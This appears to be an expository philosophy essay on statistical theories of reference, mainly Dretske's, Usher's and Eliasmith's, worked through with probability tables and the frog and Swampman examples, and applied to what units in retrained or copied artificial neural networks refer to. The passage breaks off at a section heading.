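# Statistical theories of reference from computational neuroscience, and their use on artificial networks

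## Dretske's theory of information and the problem of error

A theory of reference explains what makes one thing stand for another, such as why the word "dog", a thought about dogs or a pattern of firing in a brain is about dogs. Philosophers who want an explanation compatible with natural science often start from causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories on which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Statistical theories of reference belong to this family. Two of them draw on computational neuroscience, the mathematical study of how nervous systems process information. The psychologist Marius Usher presented one in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), and Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and theoretical neuroscientist, presented the other in a dissertation of 2000 and articles of 2005. Both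 hold that a neural state refers to the cause on which it depends most strongly, measured over many stimuli.

The vehicle is the physical state that represents something, and the referent is the thing it represents. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing of one neuron or of a population. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set in training, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. The vehicle in such a network would be some feature of these activations, such as the activation of one unit or a pattern across many units in a layer.

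Suppose that dogs usually trigger a state R in an animal's visual system, but a fox at dusk sometimes does too. Most people would say that R refers to dogs and is mistaken when a fox triggers it. A causal theory has to justify treating the two cases differently, because dogs and foxes both cause R.

Suppose an observer records 1,000 moments in the animal's life, noting what is in front of it and whether R occurs.

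| What is present | Moments | Moments with R | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 75 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fox | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 725 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward probability, P(R|S), is the probability that vehicle R occurs given that cause S is present. A dog is in view on 75 occasions and triggers R on 60 of them, so the forward probability is 0.8. The backward probability, P(S|R), is the probability that the cause is present given that the vehicle occurs. R occurs 100 times, 60 of them with a dog in view, so the backward probability is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the backward probability equals the forward probability multiplied by P(S)/P(R), so it is higher when the cause is more common.

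### The demand for certainty

Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) took the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much a channel transmits, and built from it an account of what a signal is about. The central condition, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates for psychologists and neuroscientists, concerns the backward probability. Against a given background, R carries the information that S if and only if

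P(S|R) = 1, while P(S) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if this is certain given the reading and was not certain without it. The dependence must also be lawful. If two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries information only about that room's temperature, because only a change there would have changed the reading.

Dretske required a probability of 1 because he thought any lower threshold would cause problems. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could give a probability of 0.91 to S being square and 0.91 to S being red. If the two are independent, the probability that S is both is about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not their conjunction. A similar problem arises for chains of signals. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, the probability of A given C may be below 0.9, so C may not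 carry the information about A even though C carries the information about B and B carries the information about A. Dretske also wanted information to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know, before looking, that it is red, and Dretske saw no non-arbitrary probability below 1 at which they would begin to know.

In *Probability and information*, a reply in the same journal, Suppes accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion that information requires certainty. A conjunction is ordinarily less likely than its parts, and people expect a copy of a copy to be somewhat degraded. Almost nothing in actual science meets the standard of certainty. Every particle counter gives some false alarms and misses some particles, yet nobody concludes that it conveys no information.

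Dretske answered the charge that certainty never occurs by arguing that talk of information presupposes fixed "channel conditions". The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but we treat that probability as zero when we calculate what the needle indicates. This works tolerably well for instruments, but it helps little with the fox at dusk, because dusk and foxes are regular parts of the animal's world. Dretske's own example of twins supports this. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door does not know that it is Jimmy if it could have been Johnny, however rarely Johnny comes home at that hour. So with P(dog|R) at 0.6, R does not carry the information that a dog is present.

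Relaxing what counts as background would not solve the other problem. If R represents S only when P(S|R) = 1, then S is the case whenever R occurs, so R can never represent S falsely. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, say that informational theories lost support for these two reasons: certainty is rare, and the theories leave no room for error.

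### The learning period

Dretske accepted that information cannot be false and used learning to explain how it can give rise to beliefs, which can be false. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. The structure then has the function of carrying that information. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure occurs without the information, and the child has a false belief. Similarly, blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, even where a careless mapmaker has put blue on dry land.

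Few found the repair convincing. Robert Cummins, in a pair of chapters beginning with *Covariance II* (1989), pointed out that it covers only learned representations, and that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If only perfect performance counts as learning, there may be no learning periods at all. Jerry Fodor (1984, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) denied that there is a principled line between learning and having learned. Fodor also argued that if a pupil being taught "dog" had met a fox at dusk on the last day of training, the pupil's "dog" state would have occurred. There is therefore as much reason to say that the pupil learned to detect dogs-or-foxes as to say dogs, unless one appeals to what the teacher meant to teach, which would be circular because it uses meaning to explain meaning.

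Dretske's answer to a similar problem makes the objection harder to escape. Every sample of water shown to a child also contains oxygen, so we need to explain why the child has learned "water" and not "contains oxygen". Dretske replied that the child does not respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen. This test is sensible, but it counts against R meaning "dog", because R also responds to a fox at dusk.

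### Disjunctions and distances

Fodor's objection is an instance of the disjunction problem, which is the difficulty of saying why a state that dogs and some foxes both trigger means "dog" and not "dog or fox". In the table, the backward probability of a dog is only 0.6, but that of a dog or a fox is 1, since R never occurs without one or the other. Dretske's condition therefore selects "dog or fox", and the 40 mistakes count as correct detections. Changing the figures doesn't help, because a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober allow that some states may have contents that are never false, but they reject theories on which no state could ever misrepresent.

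They pair it with the distality problem, which is the difficulty of saying why a state refers to a distant object and not to the light, pixels or earlier processing through which the object acts. "Dog" and "dog or fox" are different descriptions of the same moment, whereas a dog and the pattern it casts on the retina are successive links in one causal chain, and R depends on both. If a certain retinal pattern occurs on exactly the 100 occasions when R does, its forward and backward probabilities are both 1, and the dog's are both lower. Some states may well be about retinal patterns, but a theory on which no state ever refers to something outside the body, such as a dog, fails to explain most of what people take perception to be about.

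### From thresholds to comparisons

The obvious way to allow for error is to require a probability below 1, so that R refers to S whenever P(S|R) is at least, say, 0.8. A state could then refer to dogs even if one in five of its occurrences came from something else. But the R in the table, for which P(dog|R) is 0.6, would refer to dogs with a threshold of 0.6 and not with one of 0.8. Nothing in the animal or its surroundings favours one threshold over the other. Roche and Sober similarly ask why the threshold should be 0.95 and not 0.949. R would also refer to "dog or fox" wherever the threshold was set.

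Removing the threshold altogether doesn't pick out a single referent either. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao contrast Dretske's requirement with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that a signal has informational content if it changes the probability of any state of the world, and that all those changes together make up the content. This may be a fair account of what an observer could learn from a signal, but as a rule for reference it lets in far too many things. Artiga and Sebastián note that activity in a photoreceptor raises the probability that the sun is up, that its owner is awake and that the shops are open.

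A comparison needs no bar. One lists the candidate causes, meaning the classes of things that can bring about the vehicle, and asks which of them has the strongest statistical connection with it. Information theory offers a measure for a single pairing of cause and vehicle, pointwise mutual information:

log₂ [P(R|S) / P(R)].

It measures how much a particular cause raises the probability of a particular vehicle. R occurs in 100 of the 1,000 moments, so P(R) is 0.1. A dog raises this to 0.8, an eightfold increase, or 3 bits. A fox raises it to 0.2, a twofold increase, or 1 bit. The measure is symmetrical, so the backward probabilities give the same result (0.6 divided by the dogs' overall share of 0.075 is also 8).

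Average mutual information takes this pointwise quantity for every pair of values of two variables, weights each by how often the pair occurs, and adds them up. Here the variables are what is present (dog, fox or neither) and whether R occurs. R with a dog contributes 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 bits, R with a fox contributes 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 bits, and the pairs in which R is absent bring the total to about 0.27 bits. The initial uncertainty about whether R occurs is 0.47 bits, so knowing what is present removes a little over half of it. The total describes the whole arrangement and does not single out dogs or foxes. Dretske had made this complaint about the averages engineers use. He argued that one can average how much information two messages carry, but not their contents, such as the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

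### Other comparative theories

The choice of which probability to compare matters. The philosopher Dan Lloyd's dialectical theory, from the book *Simple Minds* (1989), uses the backward probability, that of an event given the state. According to Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, a state represents the event that is most probable given that state. The state must also depend on at least two input channels acting together, a single event must be able to drive those channels, and the state must be able to cause behaviour or another representation. Lloyd's example is Squint, a simple device that moves forward only when two light sensors fire at once. Its internal signal refers to a light where the two fields of view overlap, because one light there is a more likely cause than two lights in separate places. Lloyd also admits only "natural" events as referents, which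 excludes artificial combinations. Without some such restriction, "dog or fox" would always be at least as probable as "dog".

Backward probabilities have a drawback, though, because they depend on how common dogs and foxes are. If the table had 400 foxes instead of 200, with the extra 200 taken from the moments with neither a dog nor a fox, R would occur with 80 foxes and 60 dogs. A rule that picks the most probable cause would then switch the referent from dogs to foxes, even though the animal's brain hadn't changed. The forward probabilities would stay at 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for foxes.

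Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, works in the forward direction, from kinds to the terms they cause. The theory covers simple mental terms for natural kinds, such as species or chemical substances, where the thinker has no prior intention about what the term should refer to. Such a term refers to the kind whose members are most efficient in causing it. Rupert measures efficiency by a success rate. If horses have caused some mental term on 100 occasions, and on 45 of these the term was T, the success rate of horses for T is 0.45. This is close to a forward probability, except that it leaves out encounters in which the horse caused no term at all. It also differs from the share of a term's occurrences that a kind causes. Perhaps only 5 per cent of someone's thoughts of "horse" come from actual horses, and the rest from conversation and trains of thought, but when horses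 do cause a term, it is nearly always that one. A forward comparison also favours dogs over the disjunction in the table. Dogs and foxes together trigger R on 100 of 275 occasions, or 0.36, compared with 0.8 for dogs alone, and pooling a strong cause with a weaker one always lowers the rate.

Usher and Eliasmith also propose statistical theories, but both use the two directions together. Usher compares causes for a given state and states for a given cause. Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis picks out the set of causes with the highest statistical dependence on the state under all stimulus conditions, such as different lighting and distances. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats the two proposals as one approach and cites a 1983 article by Dretske as a precursor. Usher contrasts this approach with teleological theories, which fix content by a state's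 function and, as Usher reads them, trace every misrepresentation to a malfunction. On the statistical account, a healthy brain will sometimes take a fox for a dog because its processing is noisy and its categorization is probabilistic.

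## Usher's rule for what a mental state refers to

In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher proposes a theory of primitive concepts, such as a state for dogs in an animal that can tell dogs from other things. A concept refers to the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, even when something else caused it on a particular occasion. If a fox at dusk triggers the dog state, the state still refers only to dogs.

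Artiga and Sebastián condense the theory into two inequalities. A state Rᵢ refers to a cause Sᵢ if and only if

1. P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ) for every rival cause Sⱼ, and
2. P(Sᵢ|Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ|Rⱼ) for every rival state Rⱼ.

To apply the rule to a state, one lists its candidate causes and finds how often each produces it. The cause with the highest forward probability meets condition 1. One then checks whether any of the system's other states is a better sign of that cause. If none is, the cause also meets condition 2 and is the referent. In the 2004 comment on Ryder, Usher adds that the referent must be able to cause the state, so something that merely tends to accompany the state doesn't qualify.

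### From mutual information to two inequalities

Both conditions come from pointwise mutual information, which one can write in two equivalent ways:

log₂ [P(R|S) / P(R)] = log₂ [P(S|R) / P(S)].

Suppose we want to know whether a state called DOG has more information in common with dogs or with foxes. Using the left-hand form, we compare

log₂ [P(DOG|dog) / P(DOG)] with log₂ [P(DOG|fox) / P(DOG)].

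Both fractions have the same denominator, and a logarithm rises with the number inside it, so the first quantity is larger exactly when P(DOG|dog) is larger than P(DOG|fox), which is condition 1. To compare how much information DOG and another state, ANIMAL, each have in common with dogs, we can use the right-hand form, because its denominator is P(dog) for both states. DOG has more exactly when P(dog|DOG) is larger than P(dog|ANIMAL), which is condition 2.

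The rule needs no threshold because it depends only on which probability is larger, not on how large either is or how far apart they are. For the same reason, it tolerates some errors in measurement. An experimenter who missed half the occurrences of DOG at random would halve all its forward probabilities but still rank them correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose an animal meets dogs 5 per cent of the time, foxes 5 per cent of the time and neither the other 90 per cent. It has two states, DOG and ANIMAL, which respond as follows.

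| What is present | Base rate | Forward probability of DOG | Pointwise information with DOG | Backward probability given DOG | Forward probability of ANIMAL | Backward probability given ANIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.8 | 3 bits | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Fox | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.58 bits | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.05 | −1 bit | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The overall probability of DOG is (0.05 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.3) + (0.90 × 0.05), or 0.10. This probability rises eightfold when a dog is present, rises threefold when a fox is present, and falls by half when neither is, so dogs meet condition 1. They also meet condition 2, because a dog is present on 40 per cent of the occasions when DOG occurs and on only 25 per cent of those when ANIMAL occurs. DOG therefore refers to dogs, even though most of its occurrences are mistakes.

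Usher warns against swapping the two directions, and the table shows why. If we compared causes by their backward probabilities, DOG would refer to "neither", at 0.45 against 0.4 for dogs, because the animal spends most of its time with neither in view. If we compared states by their forward probabilities, dogs would be matched with ANIMAL rather than DOG, at 0.9 against 0.8, even though ANIMAL responds just as readily to foxes. Usher's own example is a vulnerable animal whose "danger" state goes off far more often than danger occurs. The state can still refer to danger, because condition 1 doesn't depend on what share of the alarms are false.

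*Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass, 2020) takes a signal's content to be the event whose surprisal the signal reduces the most. This more recent theory ranks causes in the same order. The surprisal of an event is −log₂ of its probability, so rarer events have higher surprisal. A dog has a surprisal of 4.32 bits before DOG occurs and 1.32 bits afterwards, a reduction of 3 bits. The reduction is 1.58 bits for a fox and −1 bit for "neither", whose surprisal rises. These reductions are the pointwise values in the table.

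Read strictly, condition 1 of Usher's rule gives ANIMAL no referent, because dogs and foxes both trigger it with a probability of 0.9 and neither probability is greater. Artiga and Sebastián discuss a remedy from Rupert, who lets a term refer to several kinds when their success rates are roughly equal and well above the rest. In Usher's rule this would mean replacing "greater than" with "at least as great as", so that ANIMAL could refer to dogs and foxes together. But ANIMAL would still fail condition 2. A dog or a fox is present on 55 per cent of the occasions when DOG occurs but only 50 per cent of those when ANIMAL occurs, because ANIMAL gives more false alarms when neither is present. If its response to "neither" fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the 50 per cent would rise to 67 and ANIMAL would meet condition 2. It is odd that a state that responds to nearly every dog and fox can lack a referent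 because another state in the same system is more accurate.

### Ryder's model of the cortex

Usher's 2004 comment responded to the philosopher Dan Ryder, who had based a theory of reference on SINBAD, a model of how cells in the cerebral cortex learn. The properties of a kind of thing tend to occur together. Water, for example, is clear, liquid at ordinary temperatures and able to dissolve salt, and its molecular structure explains why these properties occur together. Ryder calls whatever explains such a pattern a source of correlation. In SINBAD, a cell that receives many inputs gradually becomes sensitive to a set of correlated properties, and so to their source.

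Ryder's theory of reference is a version of teleosemantics, which explains a state's content by what the state is supposed to do. In the dissertation *Neurosemantics* (2002), Ryder holds that evolution gave the cortex the function of building models of the environment. Each cell then has the function of corresponding to the source of correlation that tuned it. A cell's content therefore depends on both the evolution of the cortex and the experience of the individual.

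Usher liked the model but doubted whether real neurons could carry out one of its calculations, and thought the appeal to functions added nothing. Suppose a cell learns to respond to dogs. With different initial connections, it might have learned to respond to horses, and would then have been just as useful for prediction. The evolved function would have been the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the cell refers to dogs and not horses. Usher concluded that the cell refers to dogs because it came to respond to them.

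This is right about dogs and horses, but Ryder doesn't need evolution to determine which of them a cell refers to, because the individual's learning does that. In his theory, the function instead ensures that the cell refers to the source of the correlations rather than to the fur, barking and four legs through which the cell detects it. Condition 1 doesn't guarantee this, because DOG may well respond more reliably to things that look and sound like dogs than to dogs.

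### The frog and the fly

The standard example in this debate is the frog, which snaps at any small dark thing that moves. According to one kind of teleosemantics, cells in the frog's visual system refer to flies, because the frog's ancestors survived by catching flies. On this view, if a frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system has misrepresented the pellet as a fly.

Usher repeats an objection from Jerry Fodor. If most of the small dark moving things around the ancestral frogs were flies, then the frogs that caught flies were also the frogs that caught small dark moving things, so the history fits both descriptions equally well. The philosopher Karen Neander had replied that two properties can occur together while only one is causally relevant, and that selection favours a response because of the relevant one. The prey's being dark and moving doesn't help a frog survive. Usher answers,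 following Nicholas Agar, that the prey's being a fly helps only because flies are food. By this reasoning the cells refer to nutrients. And if a frog had one state for flies and another for mosquitoes, and both led it to eat, the theory could not give the two states different contents.

Usher raises two other problems for the theory. In an example from Neander, the theory implies that a male hoverfly misrepresents an infertile female when he chases her, because chasing infertile females never helped hoverflies reproduce. Usher finds this implausible. The second problem concerns repression. The function of our belief-forming systems may be to produce true beliefs, in which case repressing a painful truth is a malfunction, or it may be to produce true beliefs except those they are supposed to repress. Usher doubts there is any practical way to find out which.

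These are good objections to theories that determine a mental state's content by the benefits to an animal's ancestors, and Usher aims them only at such theories, which Neander calls "High-Church". Usher exempts the "Low-Church" version, which deals with simpler, innate contents such as visual texture or direction of motion. But it's hard to see how Usher's own rule could make the frog's cells refer to flies. A fly sitting still doesn't trigger them, whereas small dark moving things generally do, so small dark moving things have a higher forward probability than flies. The frog that snaps at a pellet then makes no error. Someone who thinks the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly will find this no better than saying that the cells refer to nutrients.

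### Cells that changed their category

Usher's main empirical argument comes from recordings in monkeys. In *Categorical Representation of Visual Stimuli in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2001) trained monkeys to sort computer-generated images into cats and dogs. They made the images by blending three pictures of cats with three of dogs, and an image counted as a cat if it was more than half cat. Two images close to the boundary could therefore look very similar but belong to different categories, while a house cat and a cheetah looked different but belonged to the same one.

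*Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2002) describes the procedure more fully. A monkey saw one image for 600 milliseconds, waited a second and then saw another. It had to release a lever if the two were from the same category. The response to a match was the same for cats and dogs, and the monkey couldn't know during the wait whether it would have to release the lever. Any neuron that fired differently for cats and dogs during the wait was therefore not simply preparing a movement.

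The researchers also needed to distinguish neurons that followed the category from neurons that followed gradual changes in shape. For each neuron they measured the average difference in firing between images on either side of the boundary (B) and between equally spaced images within a category (W), and calculated

(B − W) / (B + W).

A neuron whose firing differed by 6 spikes per second across the boundary and by 2 within a category would score 0.5. A neuron whose firing changed steadily with shape would score about 0.

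They then retrained one monkey to sort the same images into three new categories, each centred on one of the cats and one of the dogs. Neural activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, came to reflect the new categories. To make sure the old categories weren't producing this result, they left out the series of blends that crossed both an old boundary and a new one.

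As Usher describes the result, neurons that first responded to cats later responded to animals with long legs. Under the statistical theory, these cells now refer to long-legged animals, because they respond to them most. If a cell instead referred to the thing it had the longest history with, they would still refer to cats. The stimuli were the same before and after, so the order of the forward probabilities must have changed because of a change in the monkey's brain.

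"Long legs" is Usher's interpretation, since each new category combined a cat with a dog. The experiment is also better evidence that the region's activity came to track the new categories than that particular cells changed their referents. Freedman and colleagues advanced electrodes until they picked up a clear signal, without choosing cells for what they responded to. This is a good way to get an unbiased sample before and after retraining, but it isn't designed to follow one cell through months of learning.

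Even if we accept Usher's single-cell case, it is a problem only for a crude historical theory. Ryder's theory ties a cell's referent to the source responsible for its tuning. After retraining, the new categories are responsible for that tuning, so Ryder can agree that the referent has changed. Usher anticipates this kind of reply and says it concedes that performance fixes content. That doesn't seem to follow, because the retrained cell has both the new responses and a history that explains them, and Ryder can say that the history fixes the referent. To separate the two theories, we need a case in which a cell has the present responses without the history.

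### Swampman and twin water

In a philosophical thought experiment, a creature called Swampman forms by chance from the molecules in a swamp and is physically identical to some living person. It would behave as that person does, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Neander and Ruth Millikan, both leading defenders of teleosemantics, accept that Swampman would have no beliefs or desires. Usher takes this as a reason to reject the theory. On his account, Swampman's DOG state refers to dogs from the first moment, because Swampman can tell dogs from foxes as well as the original person can.

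Artefacts help make sense of the teleosemantic view of swampman. *On thinking of kinds* (Ryder, 2006) describes a map of Oconomowoc, a Wisconsin town that happens to have the same layout as Blow-me-down in Newfoundland. The map is only of Oconomowoc, because that is the place whose layout it is supposed to match. Wallpaper with the same pattern isn't a map of anywhere. If swampman's brain is like the wallpaper, it represents nothing, however well it matches the world. Usher thinks analogies with designed objects are misleading for natural representation. The analogy does seem weaker for swampman than for the map, since swampman would respond to dogs, while the wallpaper has no tendency to respond to Oconomowoc.

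Ryder's stronger argument concerns Twin Earth, a planet imagined by Hilary Putnam. It has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Most philosophers think that our word "water" refers to H₂O and excludes XYZ, even if we couldn't tell them apart. But the two liquids would trigger our WATER state equally often. Ryder argues that no theory that relies only on a thinker's intrinsic properties, including dispositions, can exclude XYZ, and names Usher's as one such theory.

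Usher accepts that a person on Earth has a "blended" concept that includes both liquids, because the theory covers what could cause a state as well as what has caused it. Similarly, someone who knows little about trees may have a single concept for beeches and elms. Strictly speaking, the rule needs the same adjustment as for ANIMAL, since water and twin water tie on condition 1. Usher also tries to weaken the usual intuition by supposing that water in Europe and America differs in some elementary particle that has no effect on its properties. Historical theories would then imply that Europeans and Americans don't mean the same thing by "water". This argument doesn't work well against Ryder, who thinks a kind depends on whatever explains its typical properties. A particle that explains none of them wouldn't make two kinds, but H₂O and XYZ would still be different kinds because different structures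 explain why they are clear and wet.

Ryder has another objection, which seems to me harder for Usher to answer because it doesn't depend on intuitions about imaginary planets.

Detection works best under good conditions, so a theory that bases reference on the strongest connection will favour "gold in good light" over "gold". Suppose that half the dogs appear in daylight and trigger DOG with a probability of 0.95, while the other half appear at dusk and trigger it with a probability of 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but "dog in daylight" now beats "dog" on condition 1. If ANIMAL responds equally well in both lights, "dog in daylight" also passes condition 2. Usher's rule therefore favours classes that are too narrow, whereas Dretske's condition favoured ones that were too broad, such as "dog or fox".

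The natural response is to restrict the candidates to ordinary kinds. Usher suggests such a restriction by describing a cell's referent as more likely than "any other kind known by the network". But which kinds a network knows presumably depends on what its states refer to, which is what the rule is meant to establish. Ryder objects more generally that a theory of content should help explain why we find some categories natural, and so can't take those categories for granted. Ryder admits that many teleological theories have a similar problem. If detecting a kind helped an animal's ancestors, so did detecting the local signs of that kind. Dretske agreed in correspondence that his own functional theory had trouble with this.

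Heemskerk's *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2024) takes a position between the two sides. It holds that a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information, but it first uses functions to narrow the candidates. A function here, following the philosopher Robert Cummins, is what a part contributes to some capacity of the whole system, such as recognising faces. Functions in this sense don't depend on history, so swampman would have them too.

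An account of function must explain how a part can have such a function and fail to perform it. A common answer is that a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood because most other hearts pump blood, but then no heart would have that function if they all stopped at once. Heemskerk appeals instead to what a part would do under the right conditions. An alien scientist who arrived after every heart had stopped could apply electricity to one, see blood move and work out what hearts do. Heemskerk's account keeps Usher's emphasis on dispositions and gives a reason to prefer some candidates to others, although researchers interested in different capacities may assign different contents to the same cell.

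### Retrained and copied networks

Developers often take an artificial network that has learned one task and retrain it for another. Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds to cats, and the developers retrain the classifier to pick out long-legged animals. The table gives invented probabilities that the unit is active for each of four equally common kinds of image.

| Image | Before | Halfway | After |
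|---|---|---|---|
| Long-legged cat | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Short-legged cat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Long-legged dog | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Short-legged dog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All cats | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| All long-legged animals | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |

If the only candidates are cats and long-legged animals, the unit refers to cats before retraining and to long-legged animals afterwards. The unit's earlier responses don't affect its current referent, so a label that a researcher gave it before retraining may be wrong afterwards. Although the weights change gradually, the referent changes abruptly when the two probabilities cross. If long-legged cats are also a candidate, they become the referent halfway through retraining, with a probability of 0.8 against 0.65 for each of the broader classes. This is Ryder's problem of narrow classes again, but here the narrow referent has some appeal, because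 the unit might be best described at that stage as a detector of long-legged cats.

All this assumes that the unit represents something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, a 2026 paper, points out that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without containing any state that represents it.

The state must also play a role in the system's processing that depends on its content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a similar requirement to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. On its account, a state represents a feature if it carries nonzero mutual information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, and doing so enables the system's robust behaviour. Halfway through retraining, the unit in the table carries information about both cats and leg length. What it represents would then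 depend on how the rest of the network uses it, whereas on Usher's account it would depend on the unit's strongest cause.

On Usher's theory, a copy of a trained network has the same referents as the original, even though the copy itself was never trained. It has the same weights, so it gives the same activations for the same inputs, and its forward probabilities are the same. A historical theory can agree, because the copy has its weights as a result of the original's training, much as a reprinted map shows Oconomowoc because the first one did. The equivalent of swampman would be a network whose random initial weights happened to match those of a trained one. Usher's theory would give that network the same referents as the trained one, while a theory like Ryder's would give it none.

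Usher's condition 1 depends only on how a system responds to each cause, but condition 2 also depends on how common the causes are. A state can therefore lose its referent when the environment changes, even if nothing inside the system does. With the version of ANIMAL that responds to "neither" with a probability of 0.05, a dog is present in the original environment on 40 per cent of the occasions when DOG occurs and 33 per cent of those when ANIMAL occurs. If an exact copy of the system were put somewhere with no foxes, where dogs are present 5 per cent of the time and neither animal is present the other 95 per cent, the figures would be 46 per cent for DOG and 49 per cent for ANIMAL. DOG would then fail condition 2 and lose its referent. Usher could avoid this by fixing a neutral set of circumstances in which to compare the candidates. Otherwise, two identical networks can differ in what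 their units refer to because their users send them different images.

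## Eliasmith's rule for what neural activity refers to

Eliasmith (2000) introduced the statistical dependence hypothesis in his dissertation, *How Neurons Mean*. According to this hypothesis, the events relevant to the content of neural responses are the causally related set on which the neural states depend most strongly under all stimulus conditions. Usher's rule, by contrast, doesn't specify the conditions under which to compare causes.

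Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, made this a rule about referents. The referent of a vehicle is the set of causes that has the strongest statistical dependence with the neural responses, again under all stimulus conditions, as long as the set "does not fall under the computational description". The rule therefore places three constraints on a referent:

1. The vehicle depends on it more strongly than on any rival.
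2. Energy passes between it and the vehicle.
3. It lies outside the computational description of the system. This is the exclusion clause.

The dissertation already lists all three, although only the 2005 wording builds the exclusion clause into the hypothesis itself.

To apply the rule to the DOG state, we list the things that exchange energy with it, leaving out those that belong to the system's own processing. We then measure how strongly DOG depends on each remaining candidate over the full range of conditions. DOG refers to the candidate it depends on most strongly, and as with Usher's rule, this dependence doesn't have to reach a threshold. Eliasmith treats its strength as a measure of how precise the representation is. If nearly every change in a dog's position changes the activity of the neurons that track it, those neurons represent its position precisely.

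### Why dependence is not enough

Two things can depend on each other statistically without either representing the other. The clock on the Peace Tower in Ottawa strikes twelve at about the time someone in Montreal goes to lunch, but the lunch doesn't represent the clock. In Eliasmith's other example, two people are looking at the same cat. Their brains may respond so similarly that each person's neural state depends more strongly on the other's than on the cat. A rule based on dependence alone would imply that each person represents the other's brain.

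Eliasmith excludes such cases with a theory of causation from the philosopher David Fair, on which a cause passes energy or momentum to its effect. In a petrol gauge, for example, the petrol moves a float, which moves a lever, which moves the needle. Light carries energy from the cat to each person's eyes, but nothing comparable connects the two brains, so only the cat is a candidate for the referent. Eliasmith answers several of Fair's critics, but the rule doesn't need Fair's theory to be true. If causation turned out to be something else, the rule could still require a referent to exchange energy with its vehicle, without calling that exchange causal.

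The energy can flow in either direction. Some neurons control where the eyes point, so their activity comes before the eye movement. Eliasmith holds that these neurons refer to the position of the eye because their activity depends on it most strongly, statistically, and they pass energy to it through the muscles. Usher requires a referent to be able to cause the state that refers to it, which would exclude this case.

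Eliasmith also requires actual contact with the thing referred to, whereas Usher counts anything that could cause the state. Someone on Earth who has never come across twin water has received no energy from it, so their WATER state refers only to H₂O, which is the result most philosophers want. Eliasmith accepts the stranger consequence that a person's state for unicorns refers to the pictures and films of unicorns they have seen, since no unicorn has ever passed energy to anyone.

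The constraint is weaker than it seems, because energy reaches most things by some route. Eliasmith relies on this to explain how people can think about moon rocks they have never seen. An astronaut touches a rock and describes it, so energy passes from the rock to the listener through the astronaut. By the same reasoning, if the two people watching the cat start talking about it, energy passes between their brains. Each person's neural state then becomes a candidate referent for the other's, and Eliasmith would have to show that both states depend more strongly on the cat than on each other.

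A similar problem arises inside a single brain, where a neural state probably depends most strongly on the neurons that feed into it. Without a further restriction, brains would mostly represent themselves. Under Eliasmith's exclusion clause, nothing in the computational description, the account of how neurons encode and transform signals, can be a referent. The light travelling from the cat to the eye isn't part of that description, so Eliasmith needs other arguments to exclude it.

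### Vehicle, content, referent and system

Many theories of representation involve three things, such as a state, what it represents and in what context. Eliasmith suspects that this pattern comes from information theory, in which a channel carries information with respect to a receiver. But information, unlike representation, can't be false, so Eliasmith uses four terms: a vehicle represents some content, about a referent, for a system.

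The additional term separates what a representation is about from its content, which here means the properties that the vehicle ascribes to the referent. When a fox triggers DOG at dusk, the vehicle is a group of neurons, the referent on that occasion is the fox, the content is the property of being a dog, and the system is the perceiving animal's nervous system. The properties can be much simpler. For example, a cell in the retina might ascribe a certain brightness to a certain spot.

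In most causal theories, including Usher's, "content" means the referent. Eliasmith gives several reasons for distinguishing them. One is that a person and their double on Twin Earth behave the same way, although their WATER states have different referents. If meaning helps to explain behaviour, the person and their double must share some aspect of meaning that doesn't come from those referents. Another is that people can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, even though both are Venus.

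A neural state's meaning also depends on how the rest of the brain uses it. Suppose a state occurs whenever something blue is in view, but nothing else in the brain ever uses it. An outside observer could use the state to detect blue things, but Eliasmith thinks it would be odd to say that it means "blue" to the animal, since it could never affect what the animal does. The statistical rule would still assign the state a referent, so having a referent in this sense isn't enough to give it meaning.

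### The observer's perspective and the animal's

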